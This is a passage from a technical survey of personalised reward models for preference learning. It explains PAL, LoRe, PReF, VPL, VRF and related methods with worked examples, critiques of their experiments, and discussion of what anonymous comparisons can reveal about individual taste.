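| (1, 0) | 1.60 | 0.83 |
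| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| (0, 1) | −1.60 | 0.17 |

Each user's gap is the weighted average of the prototypes' gaps, here 0.75 × 1.60 + 0.25 × (−1.60) = 0.80, so it changes linearly with the weights. This follows from expanding the square: ‖x − a‖² = ‖x‖² − 2a·x + ‖a‖². The ‖a‖² term is the same for both outputs and cancels, and the ‖x‖² term is the same for every user. Only 2a·x depends on both the user and the output, and a is a weighted average. The result is exact when f is linear but generally fails when f is nonlinear, because PAL-A blends the prototypes before applying f.

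Chen and colleagues call their approach mixture modelling, but a PAL weight of 0.75 describes a person's taste, whereas a posterior of 0.75 in a mixture model expresses uncertainty about the person's type. Someone whose taste is the 75/25 blend picks A 69% of the time. After twenty of this person's choices, a mixture model with one type at each prototype would assign almost all its probability to type 1 and predict A with probability 0.83. PAL's prediction would settle near 0.69.

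### PAL-B: preferences that depend on the prompt

In PAL-A, a user's ideal point stays the same for every prompt. PAL-B replaces the prototype points with prototype functions, g_1 to g_K. Each function takes the prompt and returns a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and the user's weights blend these directions:

z_u(c) = Σ_k w_uk · g_k(c)

r_u(x, c) = f(x) · z_u(c).

The map f now takes only the output and also returns a vector of length 1. The score is the inner product of this vector and the user's blended direction, so it is high when the two point in similar directions.

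Suppose f gives a brief answer the vector (1, 0) and a detailed answer the vector (0, 1). For factual questions, both prototype functions return (1, 0), which favors the brief answer. For requests for advice, g_1 still returns (1, 0), but g_2 returns (0, 1). A user with weights (0.25, 0.75) prefers the brief answer with probability 0.73 for factual questions and 0.38 for advice. For a user with weights (0.75, 0.25), the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.62. The two users therefore agree on factual questions and disagree on advice, even though each user's weights are the same for both kinds of prompt.

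However, those weights don't change with the subject. Someone who follows g_2 on advice must also follow it on poetry and politics, so PAL-B can't represent a person who resembles one prototype on some subjects and a different one on others, unless another prototype combines the two.

Blending also weakens preferences. If two prototypes return opposite directions, equal weights cancel them, and the model predicts that the user is indifferent between all outputs for that prompt. A person with strong but varied opinions can end up with the same weights as a person who doesn't care. Blending aside, the model's confidence is limited because all the vectors have length 1 or less. The score gap can't exceed 2, so the logistic function can't give a probability above 0.88 unless the scores are first multiplied by a constant. This limit doesn't affect pairwise accuracy.

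Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They could make PAL-A competitive in most settings, but it took more engineering.

### How training works

PAL learns the shared parts and the user weights together by gradient descent:

1. Start with random values for f, the prototypes and every user's weights.
2. Draw a small batch of comparisons, with different users mixed together.
3. For each comparison, use that user's weights to compute the ideal point (PAL-A) or the blended direction for the prompt (PAL-B).
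4. Score both outputs and compute the loss, which can be the usual −ln σ(gap) or another function that penalises ranking the rejected output higher.
5. Adjust f, the prototypes and the weights of the users in the batch to lower the loss, then return to step 2.

A gradient step applied directly to the weights could make one negative. PAL instead stores K unrestricted numbers v_1 to v_K for each user and converts them to weights with the softmax function, w_k = e^(v_k) / Σ_j e^(v_j), whose outputs are always positive and sum to 1.

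For PAL-B, and for PAL-A with a linear f, one step of the logistic loss changes v_k in proportion to

(1 − p) · w_k · (G_k − G).

Here p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice, G_k is prototype k's score gap in favour of the chosen output, and G is the same gap under the user's current blend of prototypes. The update therefore moves weight towards the prototypes that favour the choice more strongly than the blend does, and the step is larger when p is low.

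PAL trains f and the prototypes on every comparison in the dataset, but it trains a user's weights only on that user's choices. In experiments on text and images, Chen and colleagues gave the user weights a learning rate 50 times that of f, so that the weights could shift more freely between prototypes.

The Tiny version of PAL freezes the backbone and trains f, a two-layer network that takes the backbone's features as input. The Large version also trains the backbone, so a good result for PAL-Large is not evidence about frozen features.

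### Adding a new user

Once PAL has learned f and the prototypes, it adds a new person by fitting only that person's K weights. Because the weights sum to 1, there is one number to estimate with two prototypes and four with five.

In the earlier example, with prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new user starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5), and the model predicts a 0.50 probability that the user prefers A to B. If the user picks A, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.69, 0.31) and raises the prediction to 0.65, without changing anything for other users. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a linear f, the number of comparisons a user must supply grows with K rather than with the length of the feature vector, provided other users have supplied enough data to learn the shared parts.

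A user with no comparisons can receive the average of the seen users' weights. Chen and colleagues compare this to the recommendations Netflix shows a new account. The average is a reasonable starting guess, but it may not match any actual user. If half the users have weights (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9), a new user gets (0.5, 0.5) and appears indifferent between A and B, even though every existing user clearly prefers one.

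Fitting only the weights can also help when existing users change their minds. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps learned reward functions fixed and updates only the individual weights on them as values shift. This avoids repeating the demanding part of training, although the fixed functions still limit which new values the weights can express.

### People outside the prototypes' convex hull

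Weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 can only produce points in the convex hull of the prototypes, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. Two prototypes give a line segment, and three usually give a triangle. If a person's ideal point lies outside the hull, no such weights can reproduce it, however many comparisons that person supplies.

The harm depends on where the person's ideal point is. If the prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a person with ideal point (2, −1) is on the line through them but beyond the (1, 0) end of the segment. This person has a stronger form of that prototype's taste and would pick A over B with probability 0.99. The nearest weights, (1, 0), give a probability of 0.83, which understates the preference but still favors A.

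Suppose a user's ideal point is (0, 0), meaning they want little of either quality. Given outputs at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6), this user prefers (0.1, 0.1) with probability 0.67. But a user whose ideal point is any blend of the two prototypes prefers (0.6, 0.6) with probability 0.57. The model therefore ranks the pair incorrectly for the user at (0, 0), and more data cannot correct this. Allowing negative weights would let the model represent (2, −1), but not (0, 0), which is not on the line through the prototypes.

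A third prototype at (0, 0) would solve the problem, but training places the prototypes where they best fit the people in the training data. Tastes that are rare in that data have little influence on the prototypes' positions, and tastes missing from it have none. PAL is therefore most likely to model people with unusual preferences poorly, though they would also gain the most from a model of their own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose, as future work, adding prototypes as new users arrive.

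A nonlinear f makes the set of possible ideal points curved in the space where PAL-A measures distance, but no choice of weights can produce an ideal point outside that set. PAL-B has the same restriction for each prompt, since a user's direction must be a weighted average of the directions its prototype functions return.

### Simulations with known ideal points

Several of PAL's main tests use planted differences, which the experimenters write into the data themselves, so they know the right answer, as they never do with real tastes. These tests can show whether a method misses differences that are there and how much data it needs to find them. They cannot show that real people differ in the planted way, or differ enough to make the method worth using.

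How well results on planted data carry over to real data depends on how similar the two are. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) finds that real preference datasets differ in how much users disagree, how consistent each user is, and how common minority views are. PAL's planted tests are mostly easy by these measures, because users disagree clearly, each user is perfectly consistent, and the groups are similar in size.

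In the simulations, Chen and colleagues drew outputs as random vectors and placed simulated users within the convex hull of a few true prototypes. Each user always chose the output that was nearer to their ideal point after a linear map, which the model had to learn. PAL-A was about 7 points more accurate at predicting held-out choices with several prototypes than with one.

A simpler simulation, in two dimensions, put every user exactly on one of three true prototypes. There were 100 users with 100 comparisons each. Accuracy was 72.2% with one learned prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. The larger gain makes sense, because users at the corners of the hull differ more than users spread through its interior. (The appendix also describes the one-prototype result as close to random, which does not fit 72.2%. A single ideal point should beat guessing here, since an output far from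 everybody is unpopular with everybody.)

In the two-prototype run, K was too small to represent all three true prototypes. One learned prototype was close to a true one and the other fell between the remaining two, so the model gave two groups of users the same preferences, which matched neither group's. When the users were instead spread through the hull, both learned prototypes were close to true ones, and the third true prototype was left unrepresented.

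Extra prototypes help only when each user supplies enough data. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) warn in *PAL*, an earlier version of the paper, that with too few comparisons per user, learning diverse preferences can make predictions worse than learning a single shared preference. This is probably because badly estimated weights put users in the wrong place, an error the shared average avoids.

For new users, about 40 comparisons were enough to reach accuracy close to that of seen users. That figure is optimistic for real people because the simulated users followed the rule that PAL-A assumes and never made a mistake. If each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of error, agreement would be 68% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), the same as in the three-day retest of ten participants. People who answer like that would need to make more comparisons to determine the same weights.

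### Pick-a-Filter: a planted taste for red or blue

Pick-a-Filter is built from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people saw two images generated from the same text prompt and chose one. When different users judged the same training pair, they agreed 94% of the time, so the data contained little disagreement to learn from. Chen and colleagues used coloured filters to add some.

They took 234 users who had each supplied more than 50 comparisons, split them into two groups of 117, and assigned one group a liking for red tones and the other a liking for blue. They kept the recorded choices and changed the images to fit them. In half of the filtered pairs, they tinted the chosen image in the colour the group was supposed to like. In the other half, they tinted the rejected image in the colour the group was supposed to dislike.

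Anyone who knows the user's group can therefore tell from the tint which image won. Without the group, the tint is very little help, because a blue image wins for one group and loses for the other. Tinting both winners and losers also prevents a model from learning that tinted images win.

With filters on every pair, PAL-B-Tiny reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single model. According to the *PAL* (2024) project page, the single model is the one-prototype version, so the two differ only in the number of prototypes. On a test set of 3,693 comparisons, a 20-point gap is far too large to be chance. PAL's lead also grew as the experimenters filtered a larger share of the pairs, as expected if the gain comes from the planted difference.

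The result shows that PAL can sort users into two groups without being given the groups, and that frozen image features contain enough colour information for PAL to use those groups. The size of the gain is much less informative because it depends on two properties of the test: how often the experimenters added a tint and how easily a small network can detect one. A real difference in taste, such as a preference for cluttered compositions, would be harder to detect and would determine fewer choices.

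The reported Pick-a-Filter results cover only users seen in training, who supplied an unusually large number of training comparisons, more than a thousand each on average. Chen and colleagues set aside other users to test adaptation but did not use them in this experiment, so it provides no evidence about estimating a person's weights from a few choices.

### Persona: simulated users with one interest each

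The Persona experiment uses statements that Anthropic collected to describe different personalities. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. Chen and colleagues gave each simulated user one of up to six personas, such as an interest in art, mathematics or sports. The user answered yes to statements that fit their persona and no to all others, so a user interested in art rejected statements about loving mathematics.

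Each persona had 10,000 users, and each user gave between 75 and 1,000 answers. With enough answers per user, accuracy for seen users rose to 100% as the number of learned prototypes approached the number of personas. In PAL-B, changing the learned space from 4 to 64 dimensions made little difference to accuracy.

Perfect accuracy is not very impressive here, because any two users with the same persona give identical answers and the six personas have at most 6,000 statements between them. Unless some statements were absent from training, almost every test question had already been answered by thousands of users with the same persona. The model only has to identify a user's persona and reproduce that group's answer. Few real people would agree with 9,999 others on every question, or be interested in art but not at all in music.

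Persona provides the new-user test that Pick-a-Filter lacks. Chen and colleagues fixed the shared parts of a model trained on four personas, fitted weights for unseen users using between 1 and 1,000 answers, and tested them on the remaining answers. With two prototypes, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. Fitting the weights took more answers when there were more prototypes, so a larger K requires more comparisons from each new user, even when the population contains that many tastes.

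## What other ways are there to share what is learned between users?

PAL scores an output by comparing it with a blend of prototypes. A simpler family of methods learns a few shared reward functions and scores an output by their weighted sum, with different weights for each user. Some later methods replace each user's fixed weights with a probability distribution, and others train a model to infer a new user's preferences from a few examples.

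### Low-rank rewards

Let e be the backbone's feature vector for a prompt and an output. A low-rank reward model gives user u the score

r_u = e · V · w_u.

All users share the basis V, which has one row per feature and K columns. Each column is a linear reward head, so e · V is a list of K scores. Each user's K weights, w_u, combine those scores into one.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes this structure from recommender systems, which approximate a huge table of ratings by multiplying two thin tables, one with K numbers per user and the other with K numbers per film, where K is small. The resulting table has a rank of at most K, which is why the approach is called "low-rank". Language models can produce too many outputs to list, so LoRe computes each output's K numbers from its features.

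The two heads from the toy case in the first section, (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and (−1.0, 0.9, 2.0), can serve as the columns of V. The first scores output A 1.15 higher than output B, and the second scores it 1.05 lower. For a user with weights (0.7, 0.3), the score gap is 0.7 × 1.15 − 0.3 × 1.05 = 0.49, so the user prefers A with probability 0.62. With weights (0.3, 0.7), the gap is −0.39 and the probability is 0.40.

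With 4,096 features and five columns, V has 20,480 entries, and the weights for 643 users add 3,215. A separate head for each user would need 2.6 million parameters. PAL's two-layer map alone needs 2.4 million in the version Bose and colleagues ran. They also point out that PAL-B fits the same general formula, with each prototype function supplying one of the basis scores.

### LoRe, PReF and reward features

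Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. They differ in whether they train the backbone, which weights they allow, and how they collect a new user's comparisons.

LoRe takes its features from a frozen reward model already trained on general preferences. It fits V and the seen users' weights together by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. The objective averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so a user with five comparisons counts as much as one with fifty. As in PAL, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For an unseen user, LoRe keeps V fixed and fits the weights to whatever comparisons that person has supplied, since it has no procedure for choosing questions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published accuracies, so the LoRe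 figures below come from other researchers' reruns.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF. The weights can be positive or negative and need not sum to a fixed total. Fitting the basis and the weights together is unstable, because the loss depends on their product and has many local minima. PReF therefore first records which output each user preferred in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a matrix as a product of smaller ones, turns this matrix into starting values for the weights and the basis scores, which ordinary training then refines.

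This starting point requires several users to have judged the same pairs. The PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the users and supply 50 labels per prompt. PReF's results on PRISM are therefore for simulated users, although the prompts and answers came from real conversations.

PReF also penalises large user weights, to determine how the overall scale is divided between the weights and the basis. The penalty made training more consistent in the paper's tests, but it cannot determine the scale on its own, because halving every weight and doubling every basis score lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the product of basis and weights.

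PReF's most distinctive feature is how it chooses questions for a new user. Let d be the list of differences between two outputs' basis scores. From the questions already asked, PReF computes the matrix

H = β·I + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability of preferring the first output, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. It then looks for the pair with the largest dᵀ H⁻¹ d, which is the pair whose score gap is most uncertain. Suppose there are two basis functions, β is 1, and the user has answered four questions in which the outputs differed by one unit on basis function 1 only. If each prediction was 0.5, the diagonal entries of H are 2 and 1. Another question of that kind would score 0.5, while a question about basis function 2 would score 1, so PReF asks about function 2. Questions with predictable answers add little to H because p(1 − p) is small.

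PReF can generate two outputs that differ in the required direction, so it does not have to find such a pair among existing outputs. With simulated users, PReF reached the same accuracy with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using a basis learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 were between GPT-4o's default answer and one adapted to those weights. The adapted answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is one of the few tests in this literature where real people judged personalised outputs. However, the volunteers never saw answers adapted to another person's weights or to the average weights, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

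In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) also use signed weights, but they train the backbone along with the basis. They replace the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, with several outputs called reward features, and train the whole network on comparisons labelled by user. They then freeze the network and fit each unseen user's weights by logistic regression. This is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

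In their main simulation, Barreto and colleagues used 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different users. After ten comparisons from an unseen user, a model with 32 reward features predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to each user did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing users miss what the users disagree about. Frozen features could have the same problem. But the refitted layer may also have done poorly because it has about 2,000 weights, which are hard to determine from ten comparisons, whereas the reward-feature model had only 32 to fit.

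Barreto and colleagues also ran a test with existing reward models in place of users, leaving each out of training in turn. They first removed every example on which two or fewer of these "users" disagreed with the majority, which favours any method that personalises. Reward features matched or beat both baselines in most cases.

### Why the sign of a weight matters

With one column v in the basis, a user's score is w_u · (e · v). If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the only possible weight is 1, so every user has the same reward function. Without the sum rule, users can differ in how strongly they prefer one output to another, but they all still rank the outputs in the same order.

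The two types in the first section illustrate this problem because they give opposite scores to outputs A, B and C. A column that produces type 1's scores fits type 1 with a weight of 1 but fits type 2 only with a weight of −1, so it cannot fit type 2 if weights must be non-negative.

Adding a second column, −v, lets the model represent both types of user. A user with weights (a, b) then has the score (a − b) · (e · v), so (1, 0) gives type 1 and (0, 1) gives type 2. Because a and b are nonnegative and sum to 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1. This limits how strong a preference the model can represent unless v is longer, but it doesn't affect which output the model ranks higher.

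Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with assigned likes and dislikes, who all judged the same answers. For 37% of the pairs of answers, at least two users had opposite preferences.

| Basis and weights | Pairwise accuracy, simulated users |
|---|---|
| One column, non-negative weights (LoRe) | 0.509 |
| One column, signed weights | 0.890 |
| Two columns, non-negative weights (LoRe) | 0.888 |

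Requiring non-negative weights means only one extra column is needed, even in a larger basis. In a plane, for example, three columns pointing 120 degrees apart can produce every direction with non-negative weights, while signed weights need two columns. As with PAL's prototypes, training may not find such an arrangement if few users in the training data hold the opposite taste.

Signed weights also have drawbacks. With a single column, a mistaken negative weight reverses every prediction for that user. Individual columns also become harder to interpret, because the data determine each user's reward function but not the columns. For example, columns v₁ and v₂ with weights (1, 1) give the same reward as columns v₁ + v₂ and v₂ with weights (1, 0). Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name PReF's basis functions and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which matched traits they had planted.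 On real data, an equally accurate basis could get quite different labels.

Eldagla and colleagues handle this by interpreting only the products of basis and weights. They write each user's weights as an average plus a personal deviation, which also lets them test whether the deviations improve predictions for real people. A later section covers that question.

### Building a basis without knowing who answered

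LoRe, PReF and reward features all need data that identifies which comparisons came from the same person, and many preference datasets don't include this. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced decomposed reward models, which don't need this information.

One method computes the difference between the frozen feature vectors of the chosen and rejected outputs in each comparison. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction serves as a linear reward head. Only the last step, setting a person's weights on the heads, needs comparisons known to come from that person.

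For example, four people might each compare two answers described by two features, length and politeness. Two choose the longer answer, two choose the shorter, and all four choose the politer one. The feature differences, chosen minus rejected, are (3, 1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (−3, 1). A pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives length no weight because the preferences cancel. Principal component analysis makes length its first direction, so the basis keeps the distinction between people who prefer longer answers and those who prefer shorter ones.

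But the same four vectors would arise if nobody cared about length and the longer answer was chosen half the time by chance. The analysis finds where chosen and rejected outputs differ, which may have little to do with where people disagree. A preference that depends on a subtle feature can rank low among the components, and keeping only the first few would then discard it.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) describes HyRe, which also builds its shared part without user identifiers. HyRe trains an ensemble of reward heads on the same pooled data, and the heads differ because they start from different random values. For a new user, it gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−L), where L is the head's total loss on that user's comparisons. This is the posterior calculation from a mixture model with equal shares, with heads in place of types.

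Suppose three heads assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to each choice a user makes. After two choices their weights are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08, and after five they are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Because the weights usually concentrate on one head like this, logistic regression on the heads' scores would work better for a user whose taste blends two heads, once there are enough comparisons to fit it.

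HyRe's update is cheap and stable, but it can only choose among distinctions that the ensemble happens to contain.

### Latent variables, and why a model may ignore them

Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each user by a latent vector z, whose entries have no set meaning. Poddar, Wan and co-authors introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). An encoder network reads a user's comparisons and returns a mean and a variance for every entry of z. Training draws a z from this distribution and passes it to the reward head along with the output's features:

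r_u(x) = R(e(x), z).

Because R is a neural network, z can change the reward in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows. A new user requires only a pass through the encoder, with no fitting. The training loss adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's distribution over z and a standard normal distribution. The penalty keeps users' distributions close together so that values of z between those of known users also give sensible rewards.

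The penalty can also make the model ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. Moving the mean of one entry of z by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the penalty. If a user has supplied four comparisons and the penalty has full weight, the move has to lower the prediction loss by an average of 0.125 per comparison to offset this. Otherwise, the total loss is lower when every user gets the same distribution, and the reward head learns to predict rewards without z. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue that VPL tends to collapse because feedback is sparse and because it infers each user in isolation.

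VPL does not always collapse. On simulated users given strong preferences, Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL scored 78% with five answers per user, compared with 77% for PReF. VPL rose to 80% with ten answers and stayed there with twenty, while PReF reached 83% and 85%. (They describe these figures as a measure of how well the model ranks outputs in one place and as win rates in another.) In a test on users seen in training, Barreto and colleagues found that VPL and reward features both scored about 61.5%.

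### Variational reward factorisation

Variational reward factorisation (VRF), which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, combines VPL's encoder with a shared basis. VRF turns a user's comparisons into weights as follows.

1. The encoder converts each comparison into a normal distribution over positions in a shared preference space.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, which gives more influence to comparisons with small variances. In one dimension, a comparison with mean 1 and variance 0.5 and another with mean 0 and variance 1 combine to a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.33.
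3. Each basis reward function also has a normal distribution in this space. VRF measures how far the user's distribution is from each of them, counting differences in both mean and spread.
4. A softmax converts the distances to weights, so nearer basis functions get more weight.

Lee and colleagues present the combined variance as a measure of uncertainty that reflects both scarce data and varied preferences. The formula in step 2 accounts for scarcity, since each added comparison shrinks the variance, but it does not account for conflict between comparisons. Two comparisons with means 1 and −1 give the same combined variance as two with means of 1, if their own variances are equal. Contradictory choices therefore raise the combined variance only if the encoder gives the individual comparisons larger variances.

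VRF also changes the training loss. When the basis functions disagree about a pair, it shrinks the user's score gap by dividing it by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the basis functions' gaps. With equal weights on gaps of 4 and −2, the average gap is 1 and s² is 9, so VRF predicts a probability of 0.62, whereas the unadjusted gap gives 0.73. The division never changes which output scores higher, so any gain in pairwise accuracy must come from its effect on training.

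The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for unseen users, as percentages. PersonalLLM is a benchmark that simulates users by blending ten existing reward models. In these experiments, each simulated user is close to one of the ten. TL;DR contains paid workers' judgments of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Method | PersonalLLM, simulated users | TL;DR, real workers | PRISM, real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
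| Single reward model | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

VRF leads the single reward model by 4.6 points on simulated users, 2.0 on the workers and 1.4 on the PRISM participants. On PRISM it leads PAL by 0.8 points, but PAL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 across five runs. On real people, no other personalised method beats the single model by more than a point, and some do worse. VPL's shortfall can't be due to posterior collapse alone, since a model that ignored z should do about as well as the single model. On PersonalLLM, PReF scored 94.4% for seen users but 81.1% for unseen ones, well below the single model, so a shared basis does not guarantee that a few comparisons will set a new user's weights well.

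VRF's advantage on PRISM also depends on both its new loss and a term that keeps the basis functions apart. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one lowered accuracy across seen and unseen users from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the single model's 60.1%. Removing the term had the same effect.

VRF improved the predicted probabilities more than the rankings. On PRISM, the average loss fell from 0.686 for the single model to 0.635 for VRF. A coin toss would give 0.693, so the single model was barely better than chance. Some of VRF's improvement may reflect less extreme predictions. The obvious check is to compare VRF with a single model whose score gaps have all been shrunk by one constant, but Lee and colleagues did not do this.

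VRF fine-tunes its backbone, Qwen3-0.6B, so none of these results show how well it would work with frozen features. Its practical advantage is speed. Once the backbone has processed the comparisons, VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds. PAL, LoRe and PReF have to fit the weights, which takes 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### Learning how to adapt

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and co-authors, 2026) proposes meta reward modelling (MRM), which keeps the weighted sum of shared reward functions but learns where a new user's weights should start. During training, the method adjusts the starting weights with a few gradient steps on some of a user's comparisons, then measures the loss on the rest. It then changes the starting weights to reduce that loss. A further objective puts extra emphasis on users whose preferences are hard to learn.

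PAL can start a new user at the average of the seen users' weights, whereas MRM learns a starting point from which a few steps lead to good weights for many different users. If fitting a user's weights is a convex problem with one solution, the starting point matters only because the adjustment stops early, since running it to the end would give the same weights from any start. A learned start therefore works much like a prior belief about users, which a few comparisons only partly change.

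*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares MRM, LoRe and a single reward head on the same frozen features. The table shows their pairwise accuracy (%) for unseen users. In the HelpSteer2 column, each simulated user weighs the rated qualities of an answer differently. Chatbot Arena collects choices from people chatting with two models side by side.

| Method | PersonalLLM, simulated | HelpSteer2, simulated | TL;DR, real | Chatbot Arena, real |
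|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features' original reward model | 82.4 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| Single head | 89.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

MRM beats the single head by 5.5 points on TL;DR but does slightly worse on Chatbot Arena. The TL;DR lead is hard to interpret because the single head did no better there than the reward model that supplied the features, and the single head's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost four points across runs. Some of MRM's gain may therefore come from a better fit to what all the workers liked. Xu and colleagues' own method, which adds automatically labelled outputs to each user's comparisons, scored highest in all four columns.

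In-context reward adaptation needs no fitting at the time of use. A transformer receives a person's earlier comparisons together with a new pair and predicts the choice directly, so adapting to someone only requires giving the model their comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a version small enough to analyze exactly, with a single layer of linear attention. For each of the person's comparisons, this model subtracts the rejected output's features from the chosen output's, and it averages these differences to get m. It predicts the score gap for a new pair as mᵀ U d, where d is the difference between the new outputs' features and U is a matrix fixed in training.

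They prove that such a model can stay wrong about some people even after unlimited comparisons. For example, if every pair differs by one unit of a single feature, and θ is a person's true weight on that feature, the average m approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4. If U is correct for the person with θ = 1, the model predicts a gap of 2.1 instead of 4 for the person with θ = 4, and so a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.98. Because tanh flattens large weights, multiplying by a fixed number can't correct the predictions for everyone. With several features, the distortion can also change which output the model ranks higher.

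Sun and colleagues propose adding response times, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In their analysis, this extra signal lets the model recover an unseen person's reward.

They also claim that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from choices alone, but the theorem does not establish this. Ordinary logistic regression recovers θ from the same choices as comparisons accumulate, if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs vary in every feature. The obstacle is the single linear layer, and a deeper network might overcome it.

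Large general-purpose models have not reliably learned a user's preferences from examples in the prompt. When Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts containing ten of a simulated user's comparisons, both models predicted the user's other choices about as well as chance. Both models date from 2024, and the simulated tastes, such as a dislike of adverbs, were unlike most people's.

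### The methods side by side

The identifiers column shows whether training requires data that identifies which comparisons came from the same person. Every method needs some comparisons from a new user before it can adapt to that user.

| Method | What users share | What is stored per user | Identifiers needed in training | Backbone frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Linear basis | K non-negative weights that sum to 1 | Yes | Yes in its tests; fine-tuning is possible |
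| PReF | Basis reward functions | K signed weights | Yes, with several users judging the same pairs | Either is possible |
| Reward features | Basis and trained backbone | K signed weights | Yes | No; frozen only when adapting to new users |
| Decomposed reward models | Principal components of the feature differences | One weight per component | No | Yes |
| HyRe | Ensemble of reward heads | One weight per head | No | Either is possible |
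| VPL | Encoder and reward head | Distribution over a latent vector | Yes | Yes in Bose and colleagues' tests |
| VRF | Encoder, basis reward functions and their distributions | K positive weights that sum to 1 | Yes | No |
| MRM | Reward functions and starting weights | Adjusted weights | Yes | Yes in Xu and colleagues' tests |
| In-context reward adaptation | Transformer | The user's comparisons, with response times in the improved version | Yes | Yes; the analysis takes the features as given |

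## What can comparisons reveal about individual taste, and how many are needed?

Unless the data record which comparisons came from the same person, even an unlimited number of comparisons may not reveal whether people disagree at all. In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would leave only one possible value for it. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error, but it cannot determine a quantity that the data do not identify.

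### One anonymous answer per person

Suppose a million people each compare outputs A and B once, nobody records who gave which answer, and 60% choose A. Any of the four populations in the table could produce this result.

| Population | Chance of picking A, by type | Overall share picking A | Same person agrees when asked twice | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 52% |
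| Two types, 75% and 25% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 60% | 58% | 52% |
| Two types, 50% each | 0.9 and 0.3 | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Two types, 60% and 40% | 1 and 0 | 60% | 100% | 52% |

The populations differ only in how often a person gives the same answer twice, which anonymous data do not show.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much anonymous answers leave open. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, so each person has a long-run average answer to the pair. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these averages across people. In the example it could be anything from 0 to 0.96. An even split is more ambiguous still, because it can arise in three quite different ways:

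- everyone has the same taste and answers inconsistently
- half the people always want A and half always want B
- nobody has a preference, but the form makes them choose.

A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and add a "no preference" button in the third, but cannot tell from anonymous forced choices which of these to do.

Asking the same person the same question twice lets us measure persistent disagreement, which is twice the difference between how often people agree with their own earlier answers and how often two different people agree. For the four rows, this gives 0, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.96. In the three-day retest, ten participants agreed with their own earlier answers 68% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret alone. If different people also agreed on 68% of those comparisons, there would be no persistent disagreement.

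The formula assumes that a person's taste is the only link between their first and second answers. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have more settled tastes than they really have. Estimates for a single pair are also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.12 from 64 repeats, so a real study would have to average over many pairs. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that followed their assumptions.

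### Why a third option helps

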